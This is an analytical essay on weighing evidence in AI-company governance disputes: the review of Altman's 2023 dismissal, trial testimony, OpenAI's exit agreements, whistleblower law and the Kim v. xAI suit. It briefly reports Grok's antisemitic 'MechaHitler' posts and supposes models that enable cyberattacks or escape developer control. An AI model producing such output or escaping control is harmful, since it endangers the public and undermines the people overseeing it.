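The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. They considered management and governance issues raised with the old board and others they identified themselves. That is a lot of work, but outsiders can't tell from it how freely people talked to the lawyers. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees cooperated, without saying whether anyone refused. Altman was running the company again by then, so an employee with a complaint about him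 would have been taking it to lawyers hired by the company's board. *An OA update*, a forum post from the last weeks of the review, passed on a claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. The claim is hearsay, but OpenAI could have confirmed or denied it in the summary.

WilmerHale may never have written a report on its inquiry, although people often refer to an unpublished one. Tech Brew, in an item about a later *New Yorker* investigation, reported that the inquiry did not produce a written report. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions findings and lawyers briefing the committee "several times", but no report. A company may prefer to hear findings aloud because opponents in a lawsuit can demand a document. Without a written report, though, a later board or a regulator would have much less to read.

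The committee's independence is harder to judge. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had not been on the board that fired Altman. But GeekWire describes a trial exhibit, a text thread with Microsoft executives from 21 November, in which Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Other facts weaken this as evidence that the panel was friendly to him. D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him. Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" that he would accept to save the company, and Microsoft's president thought Summers too unpredictable. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of either new director.

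Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, which may have mattered more than their loyalties. If the lawyers had found that he had to be removed, the committee would have had to undo that settlement. Instead, it recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him.

### What the findings meant

According to the summary, the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but "his conduct did not mandate removal". Conduct mandates removal only if it is so bad that no responsible board could keep the person. Altman's conduct could therefore have justified the dismissal without requiring it.

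Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% chance that Altman did nothing serious, a 50% chance that he did something a reasonable board could fire him for, and a 20% chance that he did something any board would have to fire him for. If the lawyers were right, their finding eliminates only the last possibility, and the other two rise to 37.5% and 62.5%. The chance of serious misconduct therefore falls from 70% to 62.5%, a much smaller drop than a reader would expect from the word "cleared". The finding about discretion adds little, because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive for almost any honest reason, including a poor one.

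The lawyers also found that the decision was not prompted by worries about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. That list leaves out the board, which the old directors had accused Altman of misleading. They had not accused him of misleading investors, customers or business partners.

The phrase about product safety is also narrower than it looks. A director may think a model is safe and still object that the chief executive gave a false account of how the company had checked it. The dismissal would then be about honesty, even though the false statement concerned safety. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the finding that the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

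WilmerHale's finding that the public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" deserved more attention than it received. The directors' stated reason was that Altman had not been candid, so the lawyers were confirming that this was their real reason. The finding is strong evidence of the directors' motive, especially because OpenAI published it while Altman was running the company, but it doesn't establish that they had judged him correctly.

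WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable and without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement. WilmerHale endorsed the announcement's account of the decision and the reasons for it, but that does not mean it endorsed the description of how carefully the board had worked.

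Some of these distinctions were missing from press coverage. The Japan Times reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired", which is accurate only with the qualifier at the end. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from, but also wrote that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman". The published summary contains no such finding, and a board may be right to fire someone even when it does not have to.

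### What the people involved said later

Toner gave her first detailed public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Taylor replied for the board by citing WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about matters such as product safety or finances. That finding did not address her complaint, which was about what Altman had told the directors and what he had kept from them.

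More evidence came out in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified at the 2026 trial that there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2026) reported that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

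Murati gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). If her account is right, this is the kind of episode that WilmerHale's finding about product safety does not rule out.

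Altman denied the central accusation. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and spoke of "misunderstandings". He also said he wasn't aware of some of the specific allegations.

Outsiders can learn most about the quality of the board's evidence from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which contains extracts from his sworn testimony of October 2025. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

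Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. She also supplied the claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented in the dispute over the safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review of that model, Sutskever said he had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

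The directors therefore had fewer independent sources than the memo's length might suggest. If Murati had been mistaken, Sutskever would have repeated her mistake in his memo to them. But the case against Altman also has other sources. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how he would run the company. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had strengthened concerns the directors already had. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, wrote an older set of notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the *New Yorker* in April 2026 described memos by Amodei and other employees as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

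None of these people is neutral. Amodei, Murati and Sutskever have all founded AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. Sutskever also had reasons to favor OpenAI, because he still had a financial stake in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. That makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. All of them except Amodei gave their accounts under oath, and a lawyer for OpenAI exposed most of the weaknesses in Sutskever's memo by questioning him. WilmerHale's interviews may have been just as searching, but outsiders cannot read them.

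The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would have addressed OpenAI's duties as a charity, and only indirectly what Altman told his directors in 2023.

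Most people followed the testimony through news reports, which were not always reliable. RTÉ reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. But in his deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, that "planning" was the wrong word for it, and that he collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Murati described Musk as "creating chaos". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she said this about Altman, which is more plausible because she had complained to him in writing about "chaos and churn" in 2022. Where a transcript exists, it is worth reading before drawing conclusions from a quotation.

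### Which early judgements held up

The directors' own explanation for the dismissal is now the best supported. WilmerHale confirmed that it was their real reason, and several witnesses have described conduct that fits it. Whether Altman intended to deceive anyone is still in dispute.

The theory that the board dismissed Altman over a dangerous breakthrough has little support. Toner testified that there was no single cause, which counts against it, and Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". The theory that the directors wanted slower releases has only slightly more support. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT, but the complaint was that nobody had consulted the board. Her evidence also deserves somewhat less weight because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of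 four of his children.

The closest thing to financial wrongdoing that has become public is Altman's alleged failure to tell the directors that he owned the startup fund. This is a serious matter between a chief executive and a board, but far less serious than the crimes some people imagined in November 2023.

The idea of a power struggle was partly right. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in March 2025 that Sutskever was waiting until the make-up of the board would allow Altman's removal. Sutskever confirmed this under oath, saying he wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive, that he himself was very unhappy about the idea, and that the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. OpenAI's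 summary of the review does not mention these talks. But the proposal came after the dismissal, so it is weak evidence of why the board acted. Sutskever's wish to remove Altman would also follow naturally from a belief that Altman lied.

Observers who thought the directors had handled the dismissal badly were right. Within days, MacLellan (2023) described a board "massively bungling a CEO's firing". Nadella later called the board's handling "amateur city", and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that an inexperienced board had rushed it. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

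Outsiders' worst mistake was to treat the employees' letter as evidence that the accusation was false. Murati was the first to sign it, although she had supplied much of the material against Altman. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to stop the company from being destroyed. Their signatures are good evidence that OpenAI was in danger of collapse, but no evidence that Altman had been candid. Outsiders could not know how many other employees had signed for the same reason.

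### The board's silence

The directors had some good reasons to say little. Their evidence was largely second-hand, so a detailed public accusation might have been wrong and could have led to a defamation claim. Altman was already asking Murati by text whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. Publishing the screenshots would also have exposed Murati, who still worked at the company. And the board was negotiating Altman's possible return that weekend, and a public list of his faults would have made those talks harder.

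These reasons justify withholding the memo, but they do not explain why the directors gave no details. The directors could have said that their concerns covered several episodes over time, that senior executives had provided documents, and that an outside investigator would examine the evidence and report by a certain date. This would have given employees and investors a reason to wait without identifying Murati.

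The directors gave almost no explanation to people with a great deal at stake. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the board's public sentence about candour. Even Murati, who knew much of the evidence, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. They had a substantial file that they had barely checked, but a sceptic might have inferred from their silence that they had no case.

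Explaining the decision might not have saved it. During the weekend, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not stay, but she kept working for his return. Toner thought Murati's support would have made the decision legitimate. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Many employees may likewise have accepted that Altman was difficult to trust and still preferred him to the collapse of the company.

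The directors also hurt their case when they did speak. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That may be a defensible view for a charity's director, but without an explanation of what Altman had done, her reply gave the staff good reason to side with him.

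### Reading a summary of an unpublished investigation

The most useful first step is to write down the original accusation and look in the lab's public summary for a sentence that answers it. Here the question was whether Altman had misled the board, and OpenAI did not answer this in its summary. If the lawyers had found that he had been candid, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish that finding, and could have done so without exposing anyone's private information.

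An outsider can roughly estimate how much to infer from the absence of a published finding that Altman was candid. Suppose they think it equally likely that the lawyers did or did not find him candid, and that OpenAI would have published a favourable finding 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, the lawyers would find him candid in 50, and OpenAI would leave that finding out in 10 of them. The other 50 would produce no favourable finding to publish. The lawyers would therefore have found him candid in 10 of the 60 cases without a published favourable finding, or about 17%. The remaining 83% is not the probability that they found him dishonest, because it includes cases in which they reached no conclusion or nobody asked them for one.

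Each sentence in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review is probably true. Former directors had taken part in the review and knew what had happened, so publishing a falsehood would have been a serious risk. OpenAI had much more freedom in choosing what to include. Outsiders can therefore rely on the literal meaning of each sentence, while treating the selection and emphasis as the company's argument in its own favor.

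Outsiders can also consider whom each finding suits. OpenAI's new leadership gained little from the finding that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, so that finding deserves extra weight. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal deserves less, because it supported the company's earlier decision to reinstate him. The criticism of the old board's haste also suited the new board, but Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, has since confirmed it.

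A company that can't release the findings in full can still answer several questions:

- What exactly did it ask the investigators to decide?
- Did they deliver a written report, and who has read it?
- Did they offer witnesses confidentiality, and did anyone important decline to speak?
- Did the investigators write or approve the published summary?
- May the people they interviewed discuss the matter in public?

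The last of these is especially important because former insiders are best placed to notice a misleading summary. When OpenAI published its findings in March 2024, many of its former employees had signed exit agreements that discouraged them from criticising the company.

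## OpenAI's exit agreements and the channels for whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that restricted for life what they could say about the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that Adam Scholl co-wrote soon after the terms became public, quotes the main clauses. A person who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke either promise became liable, without limit, for the damage OpenAI suffered.

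Departing employees had a strong financial reason to sign. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also exclude equity holders from the occasional sales in which staff turned their equity into cash. A former employee from 2017 replied to the post that their own agreement had contained no such threat, because OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no equity to give. According to this reply, the threat applied only to people who worked there after 2019.

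Former employees disagree about how much the agreement restrained them. The post originally described it as a ban on anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought one clause was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships. Another former employee, who later worked at METR, signed assuming that reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed, and later learned from lawyers that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But a former employee who relied on that advice would have risked a lawsuit against a much richer opponent.

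### What the silence of former staff was worth

Suppose ten well-informed people leave a company. Each has a 30% chance of speaking publicly about a serious safety problem if the company has one, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. An outsider who initially thinks a serious problem is 50% likely and hears nothing from any of them should multiply the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.95 ten times, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

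Suppose all ten have signed an agreement that makes them a tenth as likely to speak, which reduces the chances to 3% and 0.5%. Their silence then lowers the probability only to 44%. Both figures hold only if the ten decide independently. Real colleagues often share friends and lawyers, so their silence would be even weaker evidence.

The duty to keep the agreement secret made this worse. Outsiders who had never heard of it would have done the first calculation instead of the second, and felt reassured without good reason.

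The agreement did much less to weaken speech as evidence. In both versions of the example, a person is six times as likely to speak if the problem is real as if it is not. The ratio might even rise under a restrictive agreement, since people with weak complaints would probably be the first to decide not to risk speaking.

Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. They were particularly worried about former staff who had moved to government safety institutes or to organisations that evaluate AI models. They took several people off their list after hearing from them, including three who had never signed and Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, whom OpenAI had recently released. One person replied that evaluators avoid criticising companies anyway, because they want to look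 impartial. That may be true, but readers of an evaluation should still know whether its author could lose money by criticising the company.

The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make others' silence more noticeable. This works only partly. One person wanted to announce their release, then realised that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to hide the agreement. They had to ask the company for permission to mention it. Others may have stayed quiet for the same reason, or because they had never signed and saw no need to reply.

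### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

The secrecy ended because Daniel Kokotajlo had not signed the exit agreement. He had worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years before resigning in April 2024. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he wrote in an online comment on 11 May that he had refused the agreement and given up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

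He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. Someone who thought OpenAI was behaving responsibly would have had little reason to give up so much money for that freedom, so his refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted the company, but weaker evidence that he was right to. He was also still bound by the confidentiality he had promised OpenAI when he joined, so he could tell the public his conclusion but not the private evidence for it.

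On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Altman announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologised, and wrote that he had not known about the provisions that allowed it. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provisions and signed off on them. His claim was one of the few in this affair that could be checked against documents. The reported documents count against it, although a signature does not prove he had read the clause.

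In a memo to current and former employees, OpenAI wrote that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, unless the clause also bound the company. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat of doing so could have kept former employees from criticizing the company, because OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out if everyone complied.

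Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another company could still propose similar terms. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones, and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

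### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public about serious risks, and asked AI companies to commit to four things:

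- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk.
- They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They should support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

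The last demand is the most controversial, because it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. It also pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened for staff in April and to its new Safety and Security Committee. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, said it was very hard to tell from the outside how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

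In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A federal rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule because they made no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

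Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley later asked him for more details. AIWI notes that the SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action. The SEC usually investigates in private, so outsiders can infer little from its silence.

### Where an employee can report now

An employee with a concern has to work out which rule covers them, what they may report under it, and who may receive the report. The answers differ a good deal:

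| Route | Who may report | What counts | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected breach of the law | A public agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | Right to sue |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | A specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | Right to sue; court orders; legal fees |
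| EU AI Act | Anyone who learned of it through work, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office | Ban on retaliation |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff | A substantial, specific danger; a security weakness; a breach of the law | Federal officials or the company | None until it passes |
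| OpenAI's policy | Staff | Breaches of law or policy; AI safety concerns | Managers, several internal teams or an anonymous line | The company's promise |
| Anthropic's policy | Staff | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company's promise |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

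SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of who may report. An engineer who happens to find a failed test may not qualify, because the definition covers people responsible for managing the risk.

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who report a breach if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they say. They may go to an authority without first reporting to the company, but if they go to the press, they are protected only in limited cases, such as when the authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

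The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law might not help much if an employer in California fired them.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and two representatives introduced a matching bill in the House. It would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, let employees avoid compulsory arbitration, and entitle people who suffer retaliation to twice their back pay. Congress had not enacted it by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce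 it.

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and issued a much longer version in January 2026. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Reports about AI safety go to subject experts and senior leaders, and may reach the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California attorney general.

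AIWI considers this the most complete policy at any frontier company but found serious gaps. The ban on retaliation may not be legally binding beyond what the law already requires, and the policy describes no way to appeal and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI assessed the written policy and accepts that OpenAI may do more in practice.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version of that framework, Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Such a promise would have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI. In an index of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot block safety reports. OpenAI and Google each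 scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero.

Reporting internally also carries risk. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, does not protect people from retaliation if they report to their employer but not to the SEC. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people probably report internally first, so this figure does not show that doing so is riskier.

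### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Competitors are about to release their own models, so the company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find some charge after a disaster, but an employee fired for warning the government beforehand might have had no legal remedy as of June 2025, when Bullock and Arnold were writing.

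SB 53 now fills part of this gap, but perhaps not in their example, where the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage. That is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the employee could rely on the danger only if the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The employee might have more success reporting the false statements, since SB 53 forbids the largest developers to mislead the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The gap is smaller in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that ignores one may be breaking the law.

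The proposed federal act would go further than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Federal employees and railway workers already have similar protection when they report dangers. But the bill would not cover someone who goes to a journalist or a campaign group, and it would probably not cover fears about highly speculative future harm. Many of the concerns in the Right to Warn letter, such as human extinction through loss of control of AI, might count as speculative until a company had a specific model that seemed capable of causing such harm.

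### The xAI lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026. His lawyers set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026). Kim joined in April 2024 and says he complained repeatedly from that December that xAI was neglecting safety. He says he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later found that it treated some racial groups worse than others. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless". Ba fired him on 15 September 2025, in the week he was due to present his work to the company's leaders.

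The defendants did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). CBS News reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* that in October SpaceX testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, after missing an earlier one and receiving a subpoena.

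Kim repeated his allegations there. When council members asked about his dismissal, SpaceX's representative answered, "I do not know about that incident" (Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*). The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the representative was lying under oath. The representative works in government relations, and SpaceX did not buy xAI until five months after the dismissal, so she may not have known the details. It would be more surprising if she had never heard of the lawsuit, which had been in the news for four months. Her answer neither confirms nor denies Kim's account.

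An outsider can make some progress by assessing the allegations one at a time. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, in which it called itself "MechaHitler", were public, so nobody has to rely on Kim's account of them. They support his general view that xAI's controls were poor, but they have no bearing on whether Grok could help with weapons or why Ba fired him.

Kim probably did raise concerns in writing. He describes a report on discrimination that he sent to xAI's legal department in August 2025, copying Ba. The company would have its own copy, so he would be foolish to invent it. He also names the people he spoke to, including the company's head of legal, and any of them could contradict him under oath.

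Ba's remarks are less certain because they were apparently spoken. The most important witness is Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who allegedly opposed the dismissal and heard Ba give changing reasons for it. Hendrycks also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that appointed Kim president shortly before he sued. Outsiders should not treat the two as independent sources, though their connection does not make either of them dishonest.

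The hardest question is why Ba fired Kim. The timing looks suspicious but is weak evidence of retaliation. Kim had briefed Musk three days earlier and was about to give his presentation, but he had been reporting findings to one senior person or another since August, so a dismissal in almost any week would have come close to some report. If 90% of retaliatory dismissals and 60% of ordinary ones would have such timing, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

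Other details in the complaint support different explanations for Kim's firing. Kim had been complaining for nine months and had moved full-time to the safety team in July, which seems odd if Ba wanted to silence him. Ba allegedly said that the safety project was "not working out", which could mean either that it was failing or that it was unwelcome. Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. If so, money would partly explain a decision that he otherwise blames on his safety work.

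Kim has an obvious interest in winning. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when bad publicity would hurt most, but an honest plaintiff with a good lawyer might well choose the same week, so the date should hardly affect whether readers believe him.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that Kim pressed for more safety work and that Ba disagreed with him about it. Retaliation is a serious possibility, but the public evidence is too one-sided to establish it. Later filings may help less than people expect, because a California defendant can usually answer an unsworn complaint with a general denial of everything in it. A settlement would also leave the facts unresolved. Sworn testimony from Ba, or the company's internal messages from that September, would be much more useful.

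Even if Kim won, the jury would not have had to decide whether Grok was dangerous. Under the general California law he is using, he needs to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting illegal conduct and that his reports contributed to his dismissal. His lawyers therefore cite laws on explosives, discrimination and consumer protection to present his safety concerns as suspected breaches of the law. They might not have needed to do this if SB 53 had been in force when he was fired.

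### Whether whistleblowing works

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing comes from accounting. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that looked frivolous, and traced who had first exposed each fraud. They credited employees, who had no formal duty to find fraud, with 17% of the cases and the media with 13%. Auditors and the SEC, whose job it was to find fraud, were credited with 10% and 7%.

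Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. Of those the researchers could identify by name, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money seems to have made people more willing to take that risk. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that these rewards led to more frivolous suits.

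The SEC's reward programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. No comparable programme exists for reports of AI danger.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines more than a million internal reports from around a thousand US public companies, using records supplied by a firm that runs hotlines for employers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reports at a company was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the following three years.

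Companies with trusting staff and good managers may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the hotline itself may do little to reduce lawsuits. The result still suggests that outsiders should not be reassured when a company has received no complaints. An AI company could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised each year and how many led to a change, without revealing what they were about. OpenAI's policy does not commit it to publishing these figures.

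Both studies mostly concern misconduct that investigators can establish from records, which may not be possible in a dispute over whether a model is too dangerous.

### Partial knowledge, grudges and trade secrets

Companies can fairly object that an insider knows only some of the facts. An engineer may know that a model failed a test without knowing that another team later fixed the problem. The best response is to separate what the person saw from what they concluded. "I read the results on this date" is good evidence about the results, while "the leadership doesn't care about safety" is an inference that may rest on two meetings. A company that has the missing facts can supply them. If it only attacks the employee's character, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it has no better reply.

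Former employees may also bear grudges, and those who have lost their jobs have a reason to exaggerate, particularly if they are suing for money. But most whistleblowers suffer for speaking, so many of them will have a grievance that began after their report and could not have caused it. If a concern appears in an email from before the person fell out with the company, the later quarrel is a poor reason to dismiss it. Under the EU directive, motive does not affect whether a whistleblower is protected, which makes sense because a resentful employee may still have found a real danger.

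The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. A law that let employees publish anything they thought dangerous would also help a dishonest employee give valuable research to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill deals with this by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. US law already similarly lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That exception does not clearly cover a danger that breaks no law.

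The drawback of this compromise is that the public may never hear about the report and has to rely on the official who receives it to act.

Former employees are now freer to speak than they were in early 2024. Kokotajlo was due to testify to the New York City Council in October 2026, alongside former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). But ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover most of what people learn at work. The former OpenAI employee at METR thought the non-disparagement clause restrained critics less than these agreements did, and less than the fear of losing research collaborations or making life harder for friends still at the company. A former employee's silence is therefore still weak evidence that all is well, even if they never signed anything unusual.

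Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, has proposed a way to make employees' silence more informative. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of danger, and let its employees attach anonymous public caveats or contradictions. If employees trusted the system and nobody objected to a marked statement, outsiders would have a reason to believe it. The company would have to leave the objections up, and employees would need to be confident that it could not identify who wrote them. The METR employee endorsed the proposal in a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

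## Models held back as too dangerous to release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text, but withheld the full version. The company explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It released a much smaller version instead and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

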